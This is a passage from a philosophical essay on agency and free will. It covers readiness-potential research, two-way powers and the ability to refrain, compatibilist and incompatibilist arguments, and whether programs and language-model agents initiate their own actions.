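The term I is a weak, steady push from the instruction to move at some point, kx is a leak that pulls x back down as it rises, and cξ is random noise. The push alone is too weak to bring x to the threshold, but it keeps x close enough that a random fluctuation eventually carries it over.

According to the model, the readiness potential results from how researchers calculate it. They align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before. Each recording ends with x at the threshold, so x was usually rising just before, and the average shows a smooth climb. In a single trial, nothing special has to happen at the time when the average starts to climb.

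Schurger and his co-authors confirmed a prediction of this account. They sometimes interrupted the participants with an unpredictable sound, to which they had to respond at once by pressing the button. If the activity happened to be near the threshold when the sound came, the response should be fast. Fast responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the sound, although the participants could not have known it was coming. The review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that, on this account, the decision to move falls only about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This is close to when people say they became aware of the decision.

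The model also explains the timing that Broad asked about, at least for movements like these. The finger moves when it does because a fluctuation crossed the threshold at that moment. This does not mean that noise started the movement instead of the person, because the participants had agreed to take part and were ready to press the button. Without that readiness, the same fluctuation would have had no effect. Noise determined only the exact moment, which they had no reason to care about. When people have reasons to act at one time rather than another, the model does not imply that noise determines the timing.

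Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, asked people to watch for a target and let them skip the wait whenever they liked. In other trials the experimenters told them when to skip, so the movements were the same and only the source of the timing differed. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the decrease was larger before self-initiated ones. The accumulator model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before self-initiated skips. This suggests that self-initiated action involves a consistent process of preparation, not only random fluctuations in brain activity.

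In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) examined whether the early part of the build-up reflects a conscious intention. They told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. In roughly half the trials, a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to move. Four students showed no visible readiness potential, which left 20 for the main analysis.

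The build-up before the tone was no greater when students said they had been preparing than when they said they had not. The build-up appeared only when they failed to stop and pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds. When the researchers deliberately mixed these failures with the trials in which students reported preparing, a build-up seemed to precede the reports, which may explain why some earlier studies had linked the build-up to reported preparation. The early readiness potential is therefore a poor sign that a person has consciously begun an action. Gavenas and colleagues think that an accumulator model explains their results best, but they acknowledge that rival models can account for many of the same facts, including one in which activity rises in a straight line at a speed that varies at random.

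### Machines that wait for a prompt

A machine's movements often begin inside it, but a person has usually set it to work. This is why Nyholm wrote in 2018 that humans initiate, supervise and manage what robots do. List agrees that many AI systems only react, as when a self-driving car stays where it is until somebody gives it a destination. But he thinks such a system can still be an agent while it is active and go on standby in between, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and deals with threats that nobody defined in advance. In his view, initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

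A self-driving car waiting for a passenger is more like an employee waiting for an assignment than a hibernating animal. A hedgehog wakes up without being asked and looks for food for itself, while the passenger both activates the car and chooses its destination. Similarly, a manager starts a project, but the employee starts the phone calls and drafts that it turns out to need. We should therefore ask separately who started the task and who started each step.

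A kitchen timer doesn't start its own actions. It can ring after the cook has left the house, but the cook decided that it would ring and when. Nyholm's description fits the timer well, except that a timer doesn't need supervision.

Running for a long time without prompts does not prove that a system has initiative, since a thermostat may run for years after somebody sets the temperature. The thermostat changes how the heating and the room interact, so it could satisfy the asymmetry condition of Barandiaran and colleagues. But changes in the room's temperature trigger each switch, and the rule for switching never varies. The thermostat's objective is long-term but not complex or flexible. List argues that we should not treat it as a choosing agent, because we can explain everything it does as a mechanism.

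A language-model agent is harder to judge. Suppose a user asks one to find and fix the cause of a program's repeated crashes, then returns several hours later. The agent has run tests, made a plan, dropped it when a result contradicted it, and written a small tool that nobody requested. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) describes such systems as setting their own goals, breaking them into plans and adjusting their tactics to feedback. The user started the task, as Nyholm would expect, but nobody supervised or managed the steps, and the instruction did not mention most of them.

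Whether the steps count as prompted depends on whether we judge the language model alone or together with the program that runs it. The model produces some text and stops. The program carries out any command in the text, adds the result to a record and calls the model again. The model may therefore receive hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, though only one comes from the user and the rest arise within the combined system. It makes more sense to judge the two together, because neither could complete the task alone.

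On the causal theory, we need to know whether the agent's plan produces its steps. Researchers could test this by changing the written plan. If the agent followed the altered plan, and corrected its course when something went wrong, that would be evidence that the plan was guiding it. If it carried on as before, the written plan did not start the steps. Even evidence that the plan guides the agent would not settle whether the plan is an intention in the full sense, because philosophers disagree about what that requires. Some think a system has intentions if describing it that way helps us predict what it does, while others require the right kind of internal representation.

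The agent does worse on the conditions in *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and colleagues. They observe that a robot counts as one thing because its parts hold together mechanically, or because its designer or an observer finds its operation useful. Much the same is true of the agent. A failed repair is a problem for the user but does not threaten the agent's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency on this view, since it takes the view to require a metabolism. But *Defining Agency* explicitly allows for agents that are not alive, provided that they sustain themselves in some comparable way, which an agent that only repairs a user's program does not do.

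People take on goals from parents and employers, yet they still start the actions by which they pursue them. Similarly, the agent got its main goal from the user and did not start the task, but on the causal theory it plausibly starts many of its steps, provided that its plans guide them. How much initiative it has depends on what the instruction left open. If the user had listed every command in advance, the agent would have had no more initiative than the kitchen timer.

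## Whether an agent must be able to refrain

A sneeze begins inside the person who sneezes, but most people would say it happened to her. The obvious explanation is that she couldn't help it. Alvarez, Lowe and Steward build this explanation into their accounts of agency. All three think agency depends on a two-way power, but they disagree about what that power allows an agent to do.

### Omelettes, acts of will and arms

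Alvarez's *Agency and Two-way Powers* (2013) explains two-way powers with Anthony Kenny's distinction between ability and opportunity. A cook who knows how to make omelettes keeps this ability while she is asleep, but she has the opportunity only when she has eggs and a pan and nobody has tied her up. If she has both the ability and the opportunity, and it is still up to her whether she cooks, her ability is a two-way power. Hearing is not a two-way power, because someone with working ears who stands near a loud noise can avoid hearing it only by changing the conditions, for instance by covering her ears.

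Alvarez argues that a two-way power cannot be a pair of one-way powers because, as Aristotle said of the doctor, if conditions were right for both, both would have to take effect at once. Steward applies the same argument to a single moment. She thinks that people have a general power to stand and a general power to sit, and also the power to do either right now.

Alvarez does not require every action to be the direct exercise of a two-way power. Someone who deliberately presses a button may unwittingly start a war. She has no two-way power to start a war, because she doesn't know the button will do it, but she starts one by exercising her two-way power to press the button.

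Steward takes the basic power to be that of moving one's own body, and contrasts raising an arm with copper sulphate dissolving. Lowe locates the power in the will, which he thinks responds to reasons although nothing earlier causes it to act. Alvarez treats bodily movement as the central case of agency but also counts some omissions as agency. For example, if a person decides not to greet someone, her silence shows her agency, and the decision may consist just in staying silent.

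Lowe can easily treat mental arithmetic as an exercise of the will, whereas Steward counts it as a way of making one's body move. Alvarez objects that adding two numbers does not consist in making neurons fire, even if neurons fire when we add. This seems right, but it leaves Alvarez unsure what mental arithmetic does cause, which is awkward for a theory that describes agency as a causal power. Lowe's account is hard to apply to a spider, while Steward's requires only a body that the creature can move or keep still.

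### Portia and the lower limit

Descartes thought that animals were a kind of clockwork. In her essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward mentions a mechanical Neptune that impressed him, which threatened visitors with its trident when they stepped on a hidden button. Many later philosophers extended this view to people, while their opponents made an exception only for people. Steward argues that both sides overlooked the other animals. Claiming a power for humans alone looks like special pleading, but a power that evolved and spread through much of the animal kingdom is easier to believe in.

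She thinks that many animals settle for themselves how to pursue the goals that instinct gives them. A dog can decide whether to urinate now or run after a stick. A spider has less freedom, but it may settle where to build its web. Her most striking case is the jumping spider *Portia*, whose hour-long detour suggests to her that it can plan ahead, keep track of where things are and keep an intention even when it cannot see its prey.

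This is good evidence that the spider starts its own actions, but much weaker evidence that it can refrain, because a deterministic route planner could find the same detour. Observing more hunts would show that *Portia* does different things in similar conditions, which is less than Steward's definition requires.

Steward excludes plants and inanimate things. She expects to find agency in living things that have a range of complex and sometimes competing goals, and that may have to combine information from several sources to solve problems with no single best answer. A bacterium that follows one chemical would probably not qualify, although Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent. Apart from the requirement to be alive, none of these conditions obviously rules out machines, so her exclusion of them depends on the further claim that they can only do what their circumstances make them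 do.

Douskos (2013), in *Settling and bodily control*, objects that Steward's concept of agency covers the wrong cases. Steward wants to count unintended movements, such as jiggling a foot, as actions, and her criterion allows this because the person could have kept the foot still. But people also breathe without noticing and can hold their breath for a while, so Steward must either accept that each ordinary breath is an action or add another condition, such as awareness.

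Douskos also argues that Steward's account shares problems with the theories it opposes, including one about bodily control. Steward replies that her account requires very little control. An agent must be able not to make a given movement, but need not be able to make a particular alternative movement instead.

### Doings that people cannot help

Alvarez does take awareness into account. When a tap on the knee makes somebody's leg kick, she attributes the kick to a system within the person rather than to the person. She says the same of much of what people do while asleep, even sleepwalking that looks complex and purposeful. Blinking and ducking fall in between, and are the person's own doings to the extent that the person can bring them under conscious control.

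Threats and addictions are harder cases, because the person is fully aware of what she is doing. Alvarez maintains that she can still refrain, however unbearable the alternative. Even if everyone would sign a confession under enough pain, they would still be choosing to end the pain. Some addicts quit overnight. People with compulsions often plan carefully and stop when circumstances require it, and behavioural therapy could not begin if they were unable to refrain at all.

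On this view Noah, the boy in the study of smart wristbands, acts even when he washes his hands under stress. But the evidence shows only that people with compulsions can sometimes refrain, and Noah may at times be unable to. Alvarez points out that we have no independent measure of how much pain or desire a person can resist, so it is hard to prove whether the prisoner could have held out.

Alvarez also considers a mother who rushes into a burning house to save her children. If somebody had told her that going in would make their deaths more likely, she would have stayed outside. Alvarez concludes that the mother was able to refrain and lacked only a motive. This test changes what the mother believes, so Alvarez holds less fixed than Steward does.

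In a case from John Locke, somebody carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see. He wakes and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He seems to be exercising his agency, although he could not have left. Alvarez replies that his agency lies in choosing to stay, and that he could have chosen to leave and tried the door. The reply also works if agency is a power of bodily movement, since he could have walked to the door.

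### Frost's dilemma

Frost doubts that a single power can be two-way. Philosophers usually distinguish powers by what they are powers to do. If one description, such as "acting", covers everything the supposed two-way power does, then it is a one-way power that takes effect in various ways. Similarly, someone who can cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power. If no single description fits, there seem to be two one-way powers, one to act and one to refrain. In both cases, two-way powers no longer set agents apart from everything else.

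In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward accepts that the power has a single description but denies that this makes it one-way. The power to sing takes effect only in singing. It is two-way because a singer may sing or not, even when every condition for singing is in place. There are exactly two ways because anything either happens or doesn't.

Frost's own solution is that someone can exercise a power without doing what it is properly a power to do. On his reading of Aristotle, medicine is the power to heal, but a doctor who deliberately makes a patient ill is also using it. The doctor's knowledge explains both results. Steward replies that medicine is an unusually convenient example, because it is hard to say what the opposite of knowing French or chemistry would aim at. Frost's solution would also exclude animals that cannot reason.

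Steward's answer suits the definition better, because the definition requires only that the agent might not have acted. Frost has considered letting Steward keep the term "two-way power" if she admits that Reid's "active power" would do as well, but that would change only the name. A more serious problem is that a power which may or may not take effect in the same conditions seems very similar to an unstable atom's power to decay.

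### Soren and the cherry pie

Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, accepts that we may need the idea of a two-way power to describe decisions, but argues that such powers consist of ordinary ones. Against the view that they are basic, he argues that if reasons don't help to activate the power, they cannot explain why the agent used it as she did. Lowe rejected demands for a deeper explanation by comparing people who make them to children who keep asking "why?".

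Buckareff also objects that a basic two-way power would be a non-physical property. He argues that whatever had it would be at least partly non-physical, so believers in such powers are committed to dualism. This should not worry Steward much, because she already thinks that evolution produced a new kind of power and can accept that animals are "hybrid" things in Buckareff's sense.

To show how ordinary powers could be enough, Buckareff describes a dinner guest, Soren, who craves cherry pie but wants to avoid empty calories. Soren's desires, beliefs and intention to make up his mind each have their own powers. Together they give him a derivative power, the kind a whole has because of its parts and the relations between them. Baking soda, for example, can neutralise acid because of its atoms and the bonds between them.

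Buckareff gives each power a strength between 0 and 1, which he calls its valence. At first Soren's opposing powers balance, and the valence of the whole is 0.5. The balance tips towards eating the pie if it smells especially good, and against eating it if he is too full for another bite. If the balance never tips, he makes no decision.

This answers Alvarez's argument that two one-way powers would both have to take effect. Opposed powers can cancel each other out, as when two equally strong people pull on a rope. That is not enough for Steward, who holds that Soren could have left the pie even with exactly the same balance of powers. Buckareff replies that Soren could have decided differently because some of his powers were directed at the other decision. Buckareff leaves open whether the stronger powers made the outcome necessary.

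In that weak sense, a pair of scales with unequal weights could also have tipped the other way, since the lighter weight pushes down too. Soren differs from the scales because his opposing powers belong to desires and beliefs. Buckareff's account therefore depends mostly on reasons rather than on opposing powers.

### Whether the power is causal

Pink (2019), in *Freedom, Power and Causation*, argues that we conceive of freedom as a power, but not the kind that a stone has to break a window. He thinks we recognise other kinds. For example, a creditor who says "I release you" ends the debt because, under the rules of credit, saying those words is the release. No law of nature connects the words with this result.

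According to Pink, an ordinary cause either fixes its result or leaves it partly to chance. A heavy brick that hits a thin window has to break it. A particle might speed up another particle by one of two amounts, but then the first particle does not determine which. But we think of a free agent as determining that her hand goes up, even though her power to raise it did not guarantee that she would. Pink calls this "contingency of determination", and he infers that freedom is not a causal power.

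Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, objected that if a man determines himself, we must ask what determined him to do so. Pink answers that there is only one exercise of power. When the agent raises her hand, she also determines how she uses her power, so she needs no earlier act to determine it. This avoids the regress that threatened Reid's account.

According to the *Introduction* to the 2026 special issue, Vanessa Carr thinks that no determination, causal or not, can be contingent. She proposes that an agent's action determines its result without causing it, because the two are not separate. When someone raises an arm, the arm's rising may be part of the action or the same event as the action. The action therefore guarantees the result, although nothing before the action does.

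This explains why raising an arm guarantees that the arm rises, but not why the person raised it instead of leaving it down. Pink and Carr are arguing about what sort of power the ability to refrain is, so neither gives us a reason to drop it. We can therefore test for it without first settling whether it is causal.

### Jones, Black and the vote

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, discusses a version of his argument adapted from John Martin Fischer. Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton, and knows that Jones always blushes involuntarily when he is about to consider voting for Bush. If Black sees the blush, he will trigger a mechanism in Jones's brain that makes him decide to vote for Clinton and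 keep to that decision until he has voted. But Jones never blushes. He votes for Clinton of his own accord, and Black does nothing.

Jones seems responsible for his vote, although Black had made sure that he could not vote any other way. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. The case also challenges the view that agency requires the ability to refrain, since Jones clearly acts.

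One response is that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have blushed. Fischer objects that an involuntary blush cannot be what makes Jones responsible. Derk Pereboom adds that an alternative matters only if taking it could have got Jones "off the hook". Steward thinks both treat the principle as a rule of fairness, on which we should not blame people for what they could not avoid. She accepts that Frankfurt refuted the principle as he stated it, but argues that agency itself requires that Jones had a simpler alternative, which was not to act.

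If Jones had not exercised his power, Black would have taken his brain and body through the motions of deciding and voting. In Steward's view, those motions would have been Black's doing, and Jones would not have acted. She makes the same point about a murder in her 2020 paper. Had Black stepped in to make Jones kill Smith with an axe, Jones would have been Black's instrument, much like the axe. We say that both Jones and the axe kill, just as we say that both a doctor and a drug cure malaria, but the same word may cover different powers. Alvarez likewise denies that causing an event in someone's brain can amount to causing that person to choose.

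Steward therefore proposes a new principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they exercised a two-way power in doing it. Jones meets this condition.

Steward's reply to Frankfurt's case assumes that Black could not make Jones act by operating a mechanism in his brain. A follower of Davidson might disagree, because the causal theory could count the vote as Jones's action if the mechanism gave him an intention that guided his hand in the usual way. Steward holds that the vote would not be his action, since he could not have refrained, but the two sides disagree about whether action requires the ability to refrain. Frankfurt's case therefore does not refute her definition, and her reply does not independently support it. The reply does make the condition clearer by showing that an agent can be able to refrain without being able to succeed in doing anything else.

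### The radium atom

Even if every agent can refrain, it does not follow that everything that might have gone differently is an action. Radioactive decay is a counterexample. Steward accepted in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) that radium has a two-way power to emit a particle or not, but withdrew this in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*.

Steward's new argument compares radium with water. A bowl of water has the power to dissolve salt now, because it would start to do so if someone added salt now. Nobody can make a radium atom emit a particle now, and if it does emit one, nothing about the atom explains why it did so at this moment. Steward concludes that radium has a general power to emit radiation but no power to do so at a particular time. She still thinks a decay settles something that had been open, so on her revised view settling is not enough for a two-way power.

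If the lack of a sure trigger disqualifies the atom, it seems to disqualify the person too, because on Steward's own view no earlier conditions guarantee that a person will raise her arm at a given moment. Steward needs to say that the action depends on the person in some other way. Her essay on animals suggests that goals and perception provide this dependence. *Portia*'s route suited its aim and the position of the web, whereas an atom's decay doesn't serve any aim the atom has.

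Pink excludes chance events by requiring control. A particle may have several possible effects, but it is not up to the particle which one occurs. Pink admits that it seems impossible to describe this relation between an agent and its power without using the concept of freedom. His condition therefore correctly excludes the particle, but an observer cannot learn from it what to look for in a less obvious case.

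Alvarez's requirement is easier to apply. The ability she has in mind involves knowing how to do something, and repeated success is a rough sign of it. We can ask the cook for an omelette several times, and we can also ask her to stop. An atom doesn't succeed or fail at anything, and its chance of decaying stays the same whatever we ask.

Lowe requires an agent to have the power to respond to reasons, which also excludes the atom. But Lowe denies that reasons activate the will, and Buckareff objects that agency on such a view looks like the decay of uranium. Buckareff classes radioactive decay as a one-way power that needs no trigger. In his own account, an agent's reasons have causal powers of their own and help to produce the decision.

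Goals, know-how and reasons suggest a practical test for whether something can refrain, which is to change what is at stake and see whether it holds back. Suppose a dog leaves a sausage alone while its owner is watching and eats it once she has gone. This is evidence of control, although it does not prove that the dog could have done otherwise in exactly the same conditions. A machine that sometimes failed to act because of a Geiger counter reading would not pass, because its failures would not depend on what was at stake.

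## Whether a deterministic system can act otherwise

An engineer can test whether a chess program would act differently under identical conditions by saving its complete state and running it twice from there. It will usually make the same move both times. Nobody can run this test on a dog that left a sausage alone, because nobody can return the dog to the exact state it was in. Even programs that use random numbers often repeat themselves. Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, point out that a computer's random-number functions produce the same digits each time it restarts. If acting otherwise means being able to do something else in exactly the same state, most programs can't do it.

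Answering a question about free will for the blog Computational Complexity (2005), the AI professor David McAllester thought that an undecided person seems no different from a chess program that has not finished its calculation. The program considers several moves and works out their consequences. Only one move can result, but McAllester thought we can still truly say that the program could move a certain pawn, if we mean that the move is legal. This is a weak sense of "could", because a program that always played the first legal move on its list would have just as many legal moves. Philosophers have looked for stronger senses, and they disagree about whether a deterministic system can have an ability strong enough for agency.

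### Steward's argument from settling

Steward thinks it cannot. Her argument, whose first five steps follow the reconstruction by Clarke, in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, runs as follows:

1. When an agent acts, some matters are up to it, such as whether its arm goes up now.
2. A matter is up to an agent only if the agent settles it by acting.
3. Nobody can settle at a given time what something earlier has already settled.
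4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.
5. So if determinism is true, there are no agents.
6. There are agents, including people, cows and spiders.
7. So determinism is false.

Clarke also suggests a more exact definition of settling. An action at time t settles whether p if, given the laws, the action is sufficient for p or sufficient for not-p, and nothing before t is sufficient for either. If determinism is true, something before t is always sufficient, so no action settles anything.

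For Steward, the two conditions in the definition are connected, because only something that could have refrained can truly start an action. When a thrown brick breaks a window, or a building collapses in an earthquake and kills someone, something else made the object cause what it caused. Steward (2014), in *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, argues that earlier events influence an agent, but the agent still has to turn that influence into activity. If those events determined what the agent did, they would be the real source of the action.

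She requires only that each individual action might not have occurred, given the same past and the same laws. The laws could still make it impossible for a hungry animal to go a whole week without eating, as long as they don't make any particular act of eating inevitable.

Even so, it is surprising that watching a spider could refute a theory in physics. In *AJP Book Note*, a review of Steward's book, Antony Eagle says that a compatibilist should reject the premise that our concept of agency involves settling in this strong sense. He finds no such commitment in his own concept. He accepts that if something else settles what he does, it must do so through his action and not bypass him, but a deterministic world can meet that condition. He thinks we would still call people and animals agents if physicists discovered that deterministic laws govern every particle in their bodies.

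Eagle compares agency with adaptation. Before Darwin, people thought that a well-adapted animal owed its adaptation to a designer. When they learned that no designer was needed, they changed their idea of adaptation rather than conclude that no animal was well adapted.

Clarke objects that "settle" has more than one ordinary sense. Suppose somebody reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to experts and makes up her mind that Oswald acted alone. At that moment she settles what she believes, because her mind was not made up before. This could be true even if conditions at the beginning of the world were sufficient for her to reach that belief. She and the past settled the matter in different senses, so step 3 is false if we mix them.

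In *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee* (2014), Steward concedes that "settle at a time" is ambiguous in this way, and that she was too quick to assume that compatibilists must explain settling by the causal theory of action, which *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* (2013) also disputes. But she thinks it is an empirical question which sense belongs to our concept of agency. Drawing on developmental psychology, she argues that as infants learn to distinguish animals from other things, they come to think of an agent as something that moves its body, has a point of view, wants things, tries to do things, and does what earlier events did not make inevitable.

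If psychologists confirmed all of this, they would show what people believe about agents, but a belief that appears early in childhood can still be false. Their findings would therefore support steps 2 and 3 but weaken step 6. We can observe that spiders hunt and people wave, but if calling them agents also implies that nothing earlier fixed these movements, we can no longer tell by observation that there are any agents. Steward finds it literally incredible that the initial conditions of the universe fixed every movement of every animal, but this is an intuition about physics, and Eagle is right that it is weak evidence.

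### Whether desire can decide

Frost describes another reply to Steward, which accepts two-way powers but holds that they are compatible with determinism. On Aristotle's account, a doctor can use medical knowledge to heal or to harm, and when a patient is present, the doctor's desire determines which happens. Frost's imagined "two-way compatibilist" concludes that this power has two possible outcomes even if earlier events fixed the desire.

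Steward (2013), in *Responses*, asks why desire is not just another condition for exercising a power. If we add it to the other conditions, together they guarantee the outcome, and a doctor's power to use medical knowledge starts to look like salt's power to dissolve. She imagines a doctor whose attacks of anxiety sometimes make work impossible. Anxiety is psychological too, but its absence seems to be a condition for using medical knowledge, just as the absence of paralysis is. So the compatibilist can't exempt desire merely because it is psychological.

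Steward thinks desire is special, but for a reason that suits her own view. She suggests that the desire is often not there before the action. We see what somebody did, notice no sign of accident or pressure, and conclude that they must have wanted to do it. This is plausible for a person idly jiggling a foot, but less so for a thirsty dog on its way to a river, since the dog was thirsty before it set off and we could have used its thirst to predict where it would go. Frost's compatibilist could answer Steward's question by saying that a desire represents or aims at one of the outcomes, whereas healthy nerves and a calm mood serve all of them equally. That would be a real difference between doctors and salt, though not the one Steward wants.

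### The conditional analysis and its repairs

Compatibilists have traditionally gone further and explained what "could have done otherwise" means. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* traces their conditional analysis from David Hume in 1748 through G. E. Moore to A. J. Ayer in 1954. In its simplest form, a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she chosen to. The chess player who moved her knight could have moved her bishop, because she would have moved it if she had chosen to. This claim is consistent with determinism because it describes what would have happened if things had been slightly different.

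The standard counterexample is a person who is unable to choose, such as a man so afraid of dogs that he cannot choose to touch one. His arm works, so he would have stroked the dog in front of him if he had chosen to. The analysis therefore implies that he could have stroked it, but he couldn't. We might also require that he was able to choose to stroke it, but then "able" needs the same explanation as "could". J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer's criticisms in the 1960s persuaded many philosophers that the existing versions of the analysis had failed.

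Later compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara, compare abilities with dispositions such as fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and it would be just as fragile if the laws of nature guaranteed that nobody ever would. Similarly, a violinist reading a newspaper has the ability to play, because she is disposed to play if she tries.

Dispositions also involve complications that a simple "if" misses. Suppose a glass would turn hard in the instant before a hammer reached it. It is fragile now, although it would not break if somebody struck it. David Lewis dealt with such cases by requiring the thing to keep the relevant internal properties for long enough to respond. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* adapts this to people. Somebody has the ability to do A at time t if two things are true:

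- She has some internal property B from t until a later time t′.
- If certain conditions held during that period, they and B would together cause her to do A, and between them they would include everything that the cause needs from within her.

For the violinist, B includes her skill, and the conditions include having a violin and deciding to play. This doesn't resolve the case of the man who fears dogs, because he cannot decide to stroke the dog. The paper therefore adds that a free action must cohere with the agent's personality. Here it draws on work about people's desires concerning their own desires and about their responsiveness to reasons.

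Responsiveness to reasons is the more useful of these ideas for judging cases. We can keep the man's fear as it is and ask whether he would pull the dog away if a child needed him to. If he would not, he is unable to touch it. If he would, he was already able to touch it and only lacked a good enough reason. Unlike the original analysis, this test does not assume that he chooses to touch the dog.

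### The consequence argument

Incompatibilists reply that even if the conditional is true, a person cannot act otherwise when their past rules out its condition. Peter van Inwagen makes this precise in his consequence argument. Let P describe the complete state of the world before there were any people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q be any truth about what somebody does. "Np" means that p is true and nobody has ever had any choice about it. The argument uses two rules. Under Alpha, if p is logically necessary (written □p), then Np. Under Beta, Np and N(p → q) together imply Nq.

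1. □((P and L) → Q), which follows from determinism.
2. □(P → (L → Q)), which restates step 1.
3. N(P → (L → Q)), by Alpha.
4. NP, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → Q), by Beta from steps 3 and 4.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NQ, by Beta from steps 5 and 6.

Van Inwagen later accepted that a coin-toss counterexample defeats this form of Beta, and he redefined N to avoid it. Most compatibilists instead attack step 4 or step 6. *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) calls those who attack step 4 multiple-pasts compatibilists. They hold that if you had put this page down a moment ago, the past would have been different all along. Those who attack step 6, including Lewis, hold that the laws would have been slightly different, allowing a small "miracle" shortly before you acted. Neither group thinks that you can change the past or move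 your hand faster than light.

Both ideas have counterparts in programming. To find out what a chess program would have done in other circumstances, an engineer can change the saved starting state and run the program again, which corresponds to a different past. She can also pause the original run and alter one number in memory, which corresponds to a local miracle. She can learn something true about the program's abilities from either experiment, but the program has no power over its saved state or her interruptions. Cyr and Gilley think both kinds of compatibilism have a drawback for a similar reason: we ordinarily suppose that the past and the laws of nature limit what we can do now.

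### Possibility at different levels

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List rejects the conditional analysis because it weakens the idea that more than one course of action is really open to an agent. He agrees with Steward that agency requires some indeterminism, but argues that this indeterminism can exist at the psychological level even if physics is deterministic.

For example, suppose a woman at breakfast wants a hot drink and knows there is both tea and coffee. Call this psychological state A. Many arrangements of the particles in her brain could put her in state A, but we will consider only two, microstates 1 and 2.

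| Microstate | Psychological state | What always follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B: she makes tea |
| 2 | A | C: she makes coffee |

Each microstate has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the level of particles. But a system is deterministic at a given level only if each state at that level has one possible continuation there. State A has two, B and C, so the same system is indeterministic at the level of psychology. List's own model has six points in time and up to three microstates for each higher-level state, but it works the same way. He also notes that a system can be indeterministic at the lower level and deterministic at the higher one.

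The example shows only that the two claims are consistent. A spinning coin is also in a higher-level state that can end in heads or tails, but it has no choice. List therefore also argues that we cannot explain human behaviour without treating people as choosing between options. One taxi driver might take him to Victoria Station, and another might take him to King's Cross the next day. We can easily see what the two events have in common if we say that each driver understood the request and decided to follow it, but a description of their neurons would hardly show it. He thinks that if our best explanations need options, and options do not conflict with the rest of science, we have good provisional grounds to believe in them. We believe in unemployment on the same grounds, although it is not part of quantum mechanics.

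Cyr and Gilley object that the second possibility in such examples only reflects ignorance of the microstate. If the woman was in microstate 1, she was always going to make tea. She might have made coffee only if she had been in microstate 2, and she wasn't. They compare her to a video game player who is in game state A and believes that two continuations are open, but the one string of code underlying the game's present state leads to only one of those continuations. A player who found this out would be right to conclude that there had been no real alternative.

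List has several answers to objections of this kind. He argues that pointing to the microstate only repeats what he has already granted, since indeterminism at the psychological level means only that the psychological state does not fix what comes next. He adds that there may be no bottom level that takes precedence over the others. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between determinism and indeterminism, is at least coherent. He also denies that options are merely what agents believe to be possible, because economists distinguish the options a consumer has from those she notices. And he thinks it would be a double standard to treat possibilities in chemistry as real but those in psychology as products of our ignorance.

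His point about economists is correct but does not prove enough. An economist who says that a shopper could have bought pears means that the shop had pears and the shopper could afford them, not that the shopper's brain might have produced either choice. The first answer is also correct by definition, but that does not settle which level to use when we ask what somebody could have done.

Cyr and Gilley therefore seem right that List does not escape the older dispute. He holds the woman's psychological past fixed but lets her physical past vary, which makes him a kind of multiple-pasts compatibilist. But they also say that a new and principled reason to hold less fixed would be progress, and List arguably has one. If the psychological description contains everything we need to explain a choice, it is reasonable to ask what was possible given that description. How persuasive this is depends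 on whether psychology leaves the choice open. List admits that free will in his sense would not exist if our best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic.

### Why chance does not help

Removing determinism from a chess program would not be enough to make it an agent. An engineer could connect the program to a device that detects radioactive decay and let the device choose among the program's three best moves. Repeated runs from the same state would then give different results, but nothing in the program would control which move the device selected. If the third-best move lost the queen, the device could still select it, and the program would play worse.

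Incompatibilists who believe in free will face the same difficulty, known as the problem of luck. Alfred Mele imagines a man called Joe who makes a decision that could have gone the other way in exactly the same circumstances. Since nothing about Joe differs between the two cases, the difference in what he decides seems to be luck. In *The Truth in Compatibilism and the Truth of Libertarianism*, Steward (2009) supposes that Joe is deciding whether to move in with his girlfriend. He loves her, her flat is nicer than his bedsit and closer to work, he would save money, and he can think of no reason against it. If he might still have decided not to move in, with all these thoughts unchanged, then an inexplicable event might have taken away his control over the decision. Nobody should want that possibility, and Steward doubts that such an event would even be a choice.

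One reply is that reasons can explain a decision without guaranteeing it. Bubonic plague kills 50 to 90 per cent of untreated patients but only 5 to 10 per cent of those who take the antibiotic tetracycline. If Alice takes it and recovers, we can say she survived because of the drug, although it might have failed. Steward accepts this explanation but points out that Alice was still partly lucky. Likewise, it would be partly luck that nothing subverted Joe's decision, however good his reasons were.

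Steward herself replies by giving up the claim that Joe could have made the opposite decision. She thinks compatibilists are right that "he could have refused" often means only that he would have refused if he had seen good reason to. Her definition requires only that this particular act of deciding might not have occurred. For example, Joe might have gone on thinking a little longer.

This removes the mad decision but not all of the luck. Nothing before the moment of decision guarantees that Joe decides then rather than later. That is harmless when the timing is unimportant, but sometimes the timing matters a great deal. If a driver brakes because a child runs into the road, her braking is an action, so according to Steward it must have been possible for her not to brake just then, even with the same view of the child and the same wish to save it. The driver gains nothing from this possibility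 and would be safer without it.

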